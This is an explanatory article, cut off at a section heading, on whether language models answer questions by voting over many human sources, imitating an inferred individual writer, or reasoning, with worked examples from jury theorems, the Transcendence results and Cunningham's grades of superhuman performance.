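# Do Language Models Average Many Human Answers or Imitate Individual Writers?

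## The question and the main answers to it

A large language model is a computer program that takes the start of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by drawing tokens one after another from those probabilities. The model learns the probabilities from an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. People disagree about opinions, and also about facts, because some of them are mistaken, out of date, joking or copying somebody else's mistake. Yet a user who asks a chatbot a factual question usually gets one answer. Researchers have proposed that the model in effect combines what many people wrote, that it writes as one particular kind of person would, or that it works the answer out. The difference matters in practice because these processes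 produce errors in different cases.

In an invented example, ten sources give the height of a mountain whose true height is 2,410 metres. Four give the correct figure. Three give 2,140 because one swapped two digits and the other two copied the mistake. The remaining three give 2,400, 2,450 and 2,600.

A program that always copies the same writer gives that writer's answer, and will repeat the writer's mistakes about the next mountain too. If the program picks a writer at random each time, it is right four times in ten, and a user who asks twice may get two different heights. A plurality vote, which picks the answer with the most support even when that is less than half, gives 2,410 every time. Averaging gives 2,351, which none of the ten wrote.

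The average is off by 59 metres, which is worse than the vote but better than the ten sources' average error of 105 metres. In general, the error of an average never exceeds the average of the errors. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, uses this rule to explain how a program that only imitates people could do better than the typical person it imitates. The vote is fragile, because 2,140 would have won by five to four if the sources that gave 2,400 and 2,450 had copied the misprint instead. Voting removes scattered errors but not those that many sources share. For many questions, voting is also the only way to combine answers, because answers such as Bern and Zurich have no midpoint.

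### Training and sampling

Developers first train a model only to predict text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the base model's task roughly as predicting which tokens are most likely to follow a given text, if the text came from the same distribution as the public internet. Truth affects the prediction only indirectly. If 40% of writers give 2,410, 30% give the misprint, and nothing in the text helps tell the writers apart, the best prediction assigns those same probabilities to the two answers.

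The answer a user sees then depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the program draws from the model's probabilities unchanged, and its answers look like those of a randomly chosen writer. Near temperature 0, it almost always takes the likeliest option, and its answers look like the majority's. A single answer is therefore very weak evidence of what the model has learned from its sources.

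Most people never use a base model, because developers first finetune it, often on sample answers written by paid workers. Cunningham points out that this is still imitation, with more weight on one small group. He suspects that because these workers are mostly not experts, a model that learns to sound like them may draw less on what experts wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. The model therefore learns to produce what people approve of, which may differ from what they would have written. Cunningham cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which people preferred the summaries of a model trained in this way to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he adds that the human summarisers may not have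 been aiming at what the raters were looking for.

A model can also write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. These steps can change the answer, so the views below are easiest to compare on questions that the model answers without them.

### A weighted vote among remembered sources

In 2024 Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, proposed an explanation of how finetuned models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 arrive at true answers when they reply immediately. He wrote it as a dialogue, reported no new experiments and described parts of it as speculative.

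Evans opens with Fermat's Last Theorem. When asked whether the theorem is false, GPT-3.5-turbo answered "No". Evans is confident that the model had not gone through the proof just before replying. It could offer reasons afterwards, but they would not be what produced the answer. He notes that most people who can state the theorem are in much the same position.

On Evans's account, the model memorises a great deal of text during pretraining and stores it by meaning, so a question can call up relevant material even when the wording differs. The model gives more weight to remembered answers that fit the context and resemble the kind of source that led to truthful answers during finetuning. It then combines what it has recalled by something like an average or a majority vote. Some reasoning inside the network may adjust the result, but Evans thinks this reasoning is too limited to help much when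 everything the model recalls is wrong or irrelevant.

The answer depends heavily on how the sources are weighted. Suppose the misprint has spread to six of the ten sources, and the true height appears only on two official maps. A plain count gives the misprinted 2,140. If finetuning has made map-like sources count four times as much as the others, the correct 2,410 wins by eight to six. Finetuning that favoured the wrong kind of source would do as much harm as this does good.

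Evans compares the process with averaged forecasts, betting markets and PageRank, the method of ranking web pages by the links that point to them. Each combines many fallible human judgments and often does better than most of the individuals. Each also fails when nearly everybody is biased in the same direction, and he expects language models to fail there too. He answers people who call the models parrots by arguing that a weighted combination of thousands of answers, unlike a parrot's repetition of one person, can be more accurate than nearly all the people who gave them, even if no part of the process examines the evidence.

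He also gives a stripped-down version, which he credits to Andrew Trask. Lambert, in *Interviewing Andrew Trask on how language models should store (and access) information*, introduces Trask as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and a leader of OpenMined, an organisation that helps researchers get access to private data and AI systems. In this version the model has simply memorised its pretraining documents. Each document contains stretches of text that resemble the user's question to some degree, and whatever comes next in the document is its vote. In symbols, the support for an answer *a* to a question *q* is

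$$\text{support}(a) = \sum_{d \text{ continuing with } a} s(q,d)\; t(d)$$

where *s* measures how similar document *d* is to the question up to that point, and *t* is the extra weight that finetuning gives to documents of a truthful kind. Evans attaches a condition to *s*. A simpler model, such as BERT or GPT-2, has to supply the similarity scores, because if the large model supplied them the explanation would assume the very ability it was meant to explain.

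DeepMind's RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer) comes fairly close to this. It takes a piece of text, looks up the most similar passages in a large store, and feeds them into a network trained from the start to use them. Trask told Lambert that it performed comparably to GPT-3 at one twenty-fifth of the size. When RETRO looks up many passages at once, it can get some of the benefit of drawing on many people. Its network also reasons over the passages rather than just counting them.

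RETRO shows that a capable predictor can rely heavily on looked-up text, but it does not show that GPT-4 does the same with memories scattered through its parameters. In a retrieval system, one can read the list of passages, and Trask suggests that deleting the biology texts from the store would remove the biology from the model, though Lambert thought some would remain in the network. An ordinary model has no such list. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* even claims that ordinary training mathematically deletes the link between source and prediction, but OpenMined is promoting an alternative and has reason to state the problem strongly.

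Evans himself thinks the voting picture is inaccurate as it stands. Models can immediately answer elementary mathematics questions that appear nowhere in their training data, so there are no votes to count. He lists some ways a model could weigh evidence without writing anything down. It might recognise a true claim by something like an expert's intuition, although human experts do not trust intuition alone for hard proofs. It might combine facts internally, for example to decide whether Eisenhower was born before Orwell, though he found that GPT-4 struggled with such comparisons when the birth years were close. Or it might form a conclusion from scattered facts during training, as it learns to store them compactly. He doubts that this last method helps much with complex scientific questions, since models that have learned "A is B" do not automatically learn "B is A".

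### A writer inferred from the text

Other researchers start from the document and ask who would have written it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that a model predicting the next word sometimes forms a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far. Andreas also claims that this representation shapes what comes next, much as an author's state of mind shapes what the author writes.

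His example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Suppose the model samples "sentient" as the next word. Hardly anybody believes that rutabagas are sentient, so averaging the views of everyone who writes about root vegetables doesn't help predict the rest of the sentence. A good prediction now depends on what else a person with this odd belief would probably think.

Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single author, and trained a small neural network on them without author labels. Of the new articles the network produced, 31% fitted the first group, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the authors who believed everything. A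 simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first group, 89% of what the network generated came from that group's beliefs.

The 98% accuracy is about as high as it could be. If each token is one statement and the two sets of beliefs are equally large and do not overlap, an author who believes everything will produce five statements in a row from the same set one time in sixteen. Those runs are indistinguishable from the statements of an author who believes only that set, which limits accuracy to just under 98%.

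At the start of an article, before the first statement, the network has no information about the author, so its best prediction mixes all three groups equally. After five statements, one group has nearly all the weight. The inferred-writer view therefore predicts a mixture of many writers when the context reveals little about the author, and something closer to an individual writer when it reveals a lot. A bare factual question falls somewhere in between.

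If Cunningham is right about what he calls specialization, the question alone reveals quite a lot about who would answer it. People tend to write about what they know, so a question about water gets something like a hydrologist's answer and a question about insects something like an entomologist's. This helps only where the people who write most about a subject also know most about it. A question about astrology gets something like an astrologer's answer, and in October 2023 GPT-4 replied to a question about Virgos with a matter-of-fact list of their traits. Evans's weighting by relevance would give the same result, so the example is consistent with both his account and Andreas's.

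On the inferred-writer view, a base model as a whole need not believe anything. Andreas says that if the writers in the training data hold incompatible beliefs, beliefs exist only for the particular author the model is simulating. He cautions that real models infer authors much less cleanly than his toy network did, and that they still produced passages no coherent author would write, such as one about a person who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died but whose mother always made it for them. Results from larger models give the view some support, however. On TruthfulQA, attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful ones from roughly 38% to 58%.

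The role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues is a similar answer. It builds on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous author Janus, which describes the model as a simulator and the characters it can produce as "simulacra". In their description, a chatbot keeps a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one in advance, and each new sentence narrows that distribution.

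They explain this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that says it has picked an object has usually picked nothing, and only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

Regenerating a reply can also help distinguish kinds of factual error. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which therefore names France, the 2018 winner, as the reigning champion. They explain that the model is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person of 2018. An error of this sort should come back nearly unchanged each time, while an invented answer should vary widely. However, a vote among many writers' answers would also produce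 a steady wrong answer if most of the training text predated the final. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their account to base models and say that the effect of finetuning on it is unclear, whereas Evans mostly discusses models after finetuning, so both accounts could be right about their own stage of training.

### What an imitator of many people might learn

The views so far describe behaviour, but several quite different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Joar Skalse and a co-author listed some candidates on the online forum LessWrong. They spent less than an hour on the list and expected each item to be wrong as stated, but it is still a useful overview of the possibilities.

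One extreme answer is that the model works like a lookup table of people. It identifies which person or subculture a text came from and runs a separate routine for that person. When the kind of text is unfamiliar, the model blends similar people and still resembles an ordinary human. Finetuning can do little except select a slightly different human. A less crude version replaces the table with a continuous space of possible minds. The model estimates the writer's position in this space, which determines what the writer knows and can do. Knowledge is still divided between positions, so finetuning cannot easily bring all of it together.

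The opposite possibility is that the model learns one very capable reasoner, along with a memorised list of the biases, gaps and typical mistakes that make particular groups fall short of it. The model would then produce an ordinary answer by taking the good answer and adding a group's errors to it.

The answer at the far end is that the model reasons about people. It uses general knowledge of the world and of human beings to work out what a writer with particular knowledge, gaps in knowledge and strong feelings would write next. Such a model could handle combinations of traits that never appeared in its training data, such as a Zen Buddhist supporter of Donald Trump when every Trump supporter in the data is Christian. Finetuning could go much further with this kind of model, because it might be enough to set the imagined writer to "knows everything and reasons well". In a variant, the model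 thinks about mathematics or history with the same tools that people use, and separately works out who is writing, like a gifted person playing a less gifted one.

The forum discussion behind the list was mainly about whether a model can use all its pooled knowledge at once. One side argued that a large model has clearly memorised more of Wikipedia than any person has, and that it would be strange if it could only ever show as much of this knowledge at a time as one person might have. The other side replied that what the model shows might depend on the prompt. Some facts might appear only when the text reads as though, say, an American gun-rights activist had written it, so no single prompt would draw out everything, even if a long series of prompts would.

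### What each view predicts

All of these views predict that a good model will give Bern as the capital of Switzerland, so correct answers to familiar questions are weak evidence for any of them. Their predictions differ when an experimenter changes only how many sources give an answer, only what the prompt reveals about the writer, or only whether any source answers the question. It also helps to ask several questions in the same document and check whether the mistakes occur together. A writer who misprinted one mountain's height may have misprinted others, and a model that is imitating that writer should repeat those errors together.

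| View | What changes the answer | Errors across several questions | Questions that no source answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one writer | Only a change in that writer's own text | The same as that writer's | The writer's likely guess |
| Weighted vote | How many sources give an answer, and how relevant and reliable they seem | Those that many well-weighted sources share; the set may match no single person | Poor, since there is nothing to count |
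| Inferred writer | Clues about who is writing | Those typical of one kind of writer | Whatever that kind of writer would put |
| General reasoner | Evidence; a head count matters only as evidence | Few, unless the prompt calls for a writer who makes them | Sometimes correct |

The middle rows of the table are harder to separate than they look. If the weights in a vote depend on all of the preceding text, then a text full of one group's mistakes will give that group more votes on the next question, and the vote begins to work like an inference about who is writing. Conversely, a model that is unsure who is writing has to spread its probability over many possible writers, and at a low temperature its answer amounts to a vote among them. Evans and Andreas therefore disagree partly about how widely the weight is spread over sources when somebody asks a plain question, and how far finetuning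 shifts it.

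## What imitation training implies in theory

Part of this disagreement is mathematical and can be explored without a working language model. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked what a program that imitated its sources perfectly would do, and whether it could outperform the best of them. They assumed that the learner had unlimited data and could fit any function, so any limit they found would come from imitation itself rather than from a shortage of data or computing power.

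### What a perfect imitator learns

The set-up has *k* sources. For each training example, chance picks a question *x* and then one of the sources, each with the same probability, and that source answers. Write $f_i(y\mid x)$ for the probability that source *i* gives the answer *y*. Among all the recorded answers to *x*, the share that read *y* is then

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

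This is the mixture of the sources' answers. If two of three sources always name Bern as the Swiss capital, and the third names Bern half the time and Zurich the other half, the mixture is five-sixths Bern and one-sixth Zurich.

A model that learns to predict these answers ends up with the mixture because of the way training scores its predictions. The usual score, cross-entropy, charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. Suppose 60% of the recorded answers are Bern and 40% are Zurich, and the model gives Bern the probability *q*. Its average penalty is

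$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when *q* is 0.6. A model that is 99% sure of Bern has an average penalty of 1.85, because its penalty is so large whenever the answer is Zurich. With any number of possible answers, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data. Giving the majority answer a higher probability than its share raises the penalty, even when that answer is correct.

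To compare the model with its sources, Zhang and colleagues give every answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A source's score *R* is its average reward over a set of test questions. The model "transcends" its sources if it scores higher than the best of them. When it draws answers straight from the mixture, at temperature 1, its score is

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

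An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so the model cannot beat the best source (Proposition 1). With three sources who are right on 90%, 60% and 30% of the questions, the model is right on 60%. It would be right more often if it copied only the first source, but the training data do not show which source is best.

The result still holds if some sources write more than others, since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest value either. But it assumes that each source writes the same share of the answers to every question. Zhang and colleagues note that without this assumption, a model might outperform its sources even at temperature 1.

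A mixture of answers is also different from an average of numbers. If one source gives a bridge's length as 500 metres and another gives 1,000, the mixture assigns each figure a probability of one half and 750 a probability of zero. Averaging many answers drawn from the mixture would give about 750, but no single answer would. Cunningham's argument from averaged errors assumes numerical answers and a penalty that grows with the square of the error, and a program trained with that penalty would learn to answer 750. Cross-entropy gives no credit for being numerically close, so if no source wrote 750, it is as bad a prediction as an unrelated word. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator's expected error therefore equals the average of its sources' errors, and it gets no benefit from averaging.

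### How low temperature produces a vote

Lowering the temperature changes this. The standard rule raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature $\tau$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability, which shrinks the smallest ones by the largest factor. As the temperature approaches 0, only the answer with the most support among the sources remains, as in a plurality vote.

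Zhang and colleagues write the rule differently, dividing each probability by the temperature and then taking the exponential. At temperature 1, this turns a mixture of 60% and 40% into 55% and 45% instead of leaving it unchanged. The two versions agree as the temperature approaches 0, and the rest of their argument depends only on that limit.

The model scores better than the best source at every temperature below some threshold if and only if the plurality answer scores better than the best source (Proposition 2). As the temperature falls towards 0, the model's score approaches that of the plurality answer, so if the plurality answer beats the best source, the model must also beat it at low enough temperatures.

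Suppose that every source is right 40% of the time and that its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, 10% on each. At temperature 1, the model is also right 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, each answer is weighted by the square of its probability, which is 0.16 for the correct answer and 0.01 for each wrong one, so the model is right with probability 0.16/0.22, or about 73%. Now suppose that all the errors fall on the same wrong answer. That answer has a probability of 60%, so lowering the temperature makes the model less accurate.

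| Temperature | Correct answers if errors spread over six wrong answers | Correct answers if all errors fall on one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Limit at 0 | 100% | 0% |

If the sources are right 40% of the time, the vote is correct as long as no single wrong answer attracts more than two-thirds of the errors. In a real test, some questions would resemble the middle column and others the last. If the sources are right 40% of the time on both kinds, a model near temperature 0 scores higher than they do whenever the questions with scattered errors make up more than 40% of the test. It would get all the remaining questions wrong, and would repeat the same wrong answer each time it was asked one of them. A model can therefore have a high overall score and still do worse on a block of questions than any of the people it learned from.

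Voting can help even when every source is usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two sources and three possible answers. In a version with invented numbers, each source gives the correct answer 40% of the time, and otherwise the first gives wrong answer L and the second gives wrong answer R. A low-temperature imitation of either source alone would always be wrong. An equal mixture of the two gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 30% of the time, so a low-temperature imitation of the mixture would always be right.

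That example needs two sources, but Proposition 3 shows that one can be enough. Its source is a person who knows the answer but, with probability $\rho$, picks one of the possible answers at random instead. With ten possible answers and a $\rho$ of 0.9, the person gives the correct answer 19% of the time (10% from knowledge and 9% from lucky guesses) and each wrong answer 9% of the time. The correct answer is still the most common, so a low-temperature imitator is always right, even though the person it learned from is usually wrong.

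A model can outperform the person it imitates without drawing on anyone else, by giving the answer that person gives most often. This removes only mistakes that vary from one occasion to the next. If the person has firmly misremembered a date, the model will give the wrong date every time.

Proposition 4 again assumes several sources, but each is now a specialist who always answers correctly in their own field and picks at random everywhere else. With ten specialists in ten equally common fields and ten possible answers to each question, every specialist is right 19% of the time overall. On any given question, the specialist in that field supplies a tenth of the answers and the other nine spread theirs evenly, so the correct answer gets 19% of the mixture and each wrong answer gets 9%. These are the same probabilities as for the single noisy source, and the low-temperature model is again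 always right. Zhang and colleagues require the test to cover at least two fields, because a specialist would already have a perfect score on a test confined to their own field.

The correct answer is the most common one only because the nine who do not know it guess at random. If all nine had read the same mistaken article, that article's answer would make up 90% of the responses and the correct answer 10%.

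Zhang and colleagues tested these results with chess games and other data. They describe low temperature as removing errors and say they have no evidence that it leads to new abstract reasoning. In their mathematics, each answer is a single choice, such as a chess move, whereas a language model applies the temperature to one token at a time. Its answer at the lowest temperature can therefore differ from the most common answer in its sources. Suppose four sources give a figure as 510, three as 730, two as 740 and one as 760, and the model writes one digit at a time. The most common answer is 510, but six of the ten figures start with 7, so at the lowest temperature the model writes 7, then 3, then 0, producing 730.

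### How many sources a vote needs

In the examples above, the recorded answers fall in exactly the stated proportions. When only a handful of people have written about a subject, the proportions may differ, and a wrong answer can be the most common by chance. Mathematicians have studied how much a larger group helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces this work to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the first jury theorem in 1785.

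Condorcet's theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right and that this probability is more than one half. It also assumes that voters are right or wrong independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For example, three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 65% of the time.

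List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated how often the majority is right in larger groups. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11, 93% in a group of 51 and 98% in a group of 101. Accuracy rises much more slowly with group size when voters are barely better than a coin. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right only 74% of the time. The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of 51 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 7% of the time.

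Open questions usually have more than two possible answers, and List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality votes among any number of options. The voters must still be independent, but they no longer need to be right more than half the time. Each only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows. Under the same condition, a model in the limit at temperature 0 also gives the correct answer, because unlimited independent answers reproduce the underlying probabilities exactly.

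How fast the vote improves depends mainly on how popular the leading wrong answer is. In one of List and Goodin's cases, each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and a 35% chance of choosing the strongest wrong one, and a group of 101 gets the right result 69% of the time. In another, each voter has only a 35% chance of being right, but no wrong option has more than a 20% chance of being chosen, and a group of the same size is right 97% of the time. A less knowledgeable group can therefore vote more accurately if its wrong votes are more spread out.

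Independence is the hard condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that people vote independently just because they don't influence each other. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses and sat in the same hot room. A lying witness misleads many of them at once, so their errors are correlated. Writers on the web also share evidence, and they copy each other. A thousand pages that repeat one article amount to a single vote, but a model that learns the mixture gives them a thousand times the weight of one independent page.

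A later version of the theorem allows for shared evidence. It assumes voters are independent once the circumstances they share are fixed, and are more often competent than not. Suppose the evidence is helpful on 80% of questions, where each person is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right 30% of the time. An individual is then right on 62% of all questions. Larger groups do better but never exceed 80%, because they are more likely than smaller groups to be wrong on the misleading questions. A model that learned from an unlimited number of such people would likewise be right 62% of the time at temperature 1 and 80% of the time near 0.

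### When people write mostly about what they know

More voters cannot correct an error that most of them share, but different weights can. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop the assumption that every source answers every question equally often. They write the mixture as

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i\mid x)\,f_i(y\mid x)$$

where $g(i\mid x)$ is the probability that a text on question *x* comes from source *i*. Lawyers write more about law than doctors do, so they have more weight in the answer to a legal question. The model does not have to know who is a lawyer, because the weights are already in the proportions of the text.

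Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If both wrote equally often about both subjects, a model trained on their writing would also score 60% at temperature 1, as Proposition 1 requires. If the person who knows each subject wrote 80% of the text on it, the model would score 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), higher than either person, even at temperature 1. If the other person wrote 80% of the text on each subject, the model would score 42%.

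Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues generalises the example. For a model to beat both of two sources *a* and *b* at temperature 1, the following must hold on average over the test questions:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

The first bracket is how much better *a* does than *b* on a question, and the second is how much more of the text on that question comes from *a* than from *b*. The sources must therefore tend to write more where they are better. Abreu and colleagues prove the formula by comparing the model with each source in turn. The model's lead over *a* is the average of $g(b\mid x)(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))$, and its lead over *b* is the average of $g(a\mid x)(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))$. Both leads must be positive, and adding them gives the formula.

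The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A lawyer might be right on 95% of legal questions and 85% of medical ones, and a doctor on 30% of legal questions and 90% of medical ones. If the specialist again writes 80% of the text on each subject, the condition holds, but the model scores 85.5% overall while the lawyer alone scores 90%. The doctor's text lowers the model's legal score by more than it raises the medical one.

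Weights like these can correct a widely shared error that a simple majority vote would preserve. If a hundred people hold the same misconception and mention it once each, while ten specialists give the correct answer twenty times each, the correct answer makes up two-thirds of the answers in the text. If the specialists write it only five times each, it makes up one-third, and a low-temperature model will always repeat the misconception. Abreu and colleagues call the benefit of such weighting "skill selection" and the benefit of voting "skill denoising". Selection makes the model less accurate where the people who write the most are the least accurate, which Cunningham suspects is true of conspiracy theories and partisan politics as well as astrology.

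### How the text so far changes the weights

On the inferred-writer view, the text so far also changes the weights. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) offers a way to model this. A hidden context is first drawn at random, and the document's words are then drawn at random with probabilities that depend on it. In the paper's example, a story opens in a bar. A program that looked only at the last few words might lose track of the setting and have the characters order a three-course menu.

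If the hidden context is the identity of the writer, the weights follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of documents by writer *i*, and $P_i(t)$ the probability that this writer would produce the text *t* so far. The weight of writer *i* in the next prediction is

$$w_i(t)=\frac{\pi_i\,P_i(t)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,P_j(t)}$$

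Suppose that writer A produces 70% of the documents on some subject and writer B produces 30%. A document begins with a sentence that A would write with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Multiplying each writer's share by these probabilities gives 0.07 for A and 0.27 for B, so the probability that B is the writer rises from 30% to 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. After a second sentence that is also nine times more likely to come from B than from A, that probability reaches 97%. Andreas found the same narrowing in his toy network after a few statements.

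This can happen even if the first sentence contains no facts. If B often uses exclamation marks and often gets dates wrong, an exclamation mark in the prompt makes B's wrong dates more likely.

The same thing happens when the model has written the opening itself. At temperature 1, drawing each word in turn with these shifting weights produces exactly the same distribution of whole documents as picking one writer at the start and letting that person write everything. A perfect imitator of A and B would therefore write like A throughout in 70% of documents and like B throughout in the other 30%. Each long answer would look like one person's work even though the model had learned the mixture, and a reader would need to ask for several answers to the same prompt to see both writers.

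Low temperature breaks this equivalence, sometimes in favour of the minority. Suppose A opens documents in ten equally common ways, while B always opens the same way. Each of A's openings has a probability of 7%, and B's has 30%. Near temperature 0, the model chooses B's opening. If A never uses that opening, the model gives B all the weight from then on, and the rest of the answer expresses B's beliefs even though A wrote most of the training text. If the user had asked for only the fact, with no introduction, the model would have given A's answer, which would have had a probability of 70% against 30% for B's.

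Measurements of real models are consistent with the idea that a long answer settles into a narrow range of text, but they do not show that this range corresponds to a particular writer. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared base models with RLHF models at 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The RLHF models put nearly all of their next-token probability on a single token. When continuing their own text, they gave non-negligible probability to significantly fewer tokens than the base models did, but on reference text they gave it to slightly more. *Predicting vs. Acting* interprets this as evidence that RLHF models stay within a region of text where they are confident, which helps keep long answers coherent. That region could correspond to one kind of writer, but it could equally be a standard format that raters liked. Because their probability is so concentrated, sampling these models at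 a temperature of 1 is already much like sampling at a low temperature, so the ceiling in Proposition 1 has little bearing on a finished chatbot.

### Answers that no source gave

Zhang and colleagues assume that every question already has answers in the training data. Cunningham's model also covers questions that nobody has answered. He lists five ways an imitator can outperform people. The first two, noise and specialization, correspond roughly to denoising and selection. The other three, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge, can produce answers that nobody has written down.

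His model represents a question as a list of *p* features, each either +1 or −1, and its true answer as a weighted sum of them:

$$a=q_1w_1+q_2w_2+\dots+q_pw_p$$

A person sees the true answers to some questions and forms estimates of the unknown weights *w*. A computer then estimates the weights in the same way from the answers that people write down. If there is only one person, and they write down everything they have observed, the computer reaches the same estimates and makes the same mistakes. If the person records only some observations, the computer will usually do worse than the person.

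A computer that learns from two people can work out something that neither of them knows. An everyday version of Cunningham's example assumes that a flat's rent is a basic amount, plus a fixed amount for a lift and another for a balcony. One person knows that flats with both cost 1,500 euros and flats with only a balcony cost 1,400. The other also knows the first figure, and knows that flats with only a lift cost 1,300. Neither person can tell what a flat without a lift or a balcony costs. A computer that has read both can work out that the lift adds 100 euros and the balcony 200, so the flat costs 1,200, a figure that nobody wrote down. Cunningham calls this interpolation. The answer will be wrong if the assumption is false, for example if a balcony adds more to the rent in buildings with a lift.

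Voting could not have produced the 1,200. Abreu and colleagues describe a similar process, which they call "skill generalization", for questions that never occur in the training text. One expert may know who wrote a certain book and another where that writer was born, so neither can say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model which favours simple solutions may learn to chain the two facts, because a general rule for chaining is simpler than memorising all the combined answers. They also point out that the problem is easier if the model writes down the author's name first. Each step is then a question that some expert has answered, so selection is enough.

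In Cunningham's fourth mechanism, better priors, a computer may start from different assumptions about what patterns to expect. He imagines a model whose training text includes many astronomical observations with a regularity that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as astronomers would, using their mistaken theory. But if the prompt is the beginning of an observation record for that date, the best prediction is what an observer would see. The model could produce the more accurate answer, but only in response to the second prompt. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had done this, though he cites research from as early as the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few cues.

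The fifth mechanism relies on tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot state. For example, many people can tell a persuasive text from a dull one but cannot write a persuasive text themselves. In the model, such a person judges every example with the correct weights but has a faulty idea of those weights, and so fails to design the best example. A computer that has learned to predict the person's judgments can search for the example that would score highest. Training on human ratings makes use of people's ability to judge examples better than they can produce them.

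Whether this counts as beating people depends on the comparison. Cunningham distinguishes four grades of "superhuman" performance, each with a limit on the computer's expected squared error. The last column of the table applies them to an invented test of two questions whose true answers are both 100. One person answers 100 and 140, and the other answers 80 and 110. In the formulas, $\hat a_i$ is the answer of person *i* and *m* is the number of people.

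| Grade | The computer must do at least as well as | Limit on its squared error | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The typical person | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 525 |
| Medium | The average of everyone's answers | $\mathbb{E}[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\hat a_i)^2]$ | 362.5 |
| Strong | The best person overall | $\min_i \mathbb{E}[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 250 |
| Super-strong | Whoever is best on each question | $\mathbb{E}[\min_i(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 50 |

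The medium grade can be harder to meet than the strong one. If the two people had answered 80 and 120 to both questions, their average would have been exactly right, and so harder to match than either person's answers. Transcendence, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is the same as the strong grade except that it requires the model to do strictly better, not just equally well.

Cunningham thinks that reducing noise and combining expertise can easily reach the first three grades, and that the super-strong grade needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. He is nearly right about voting. A plurality vote always returns an answer somebody gave, so it can match the best person on a question but never do better. Averages of numbers are an exception, as the example of 80 and 120 shows, but a language model that has learned a mixture does not average numbers. When such a model gives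 a correct answer that none of its sources contain, it must have done something other than count their answers.

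## Experiments with many error-prone sources

These predictions are hard to test on ordinary training text because nobody has a full record of what its writers got right and wrong. Three studies avoid this problem by controlling the sources. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the games of weak chess players, because a chess program can grade every move. Abreu and colleagues invented a set of facts and the experts who write about them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, generated mathematics problems, each with a right and a wrong solution.

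### Chess games by weak players

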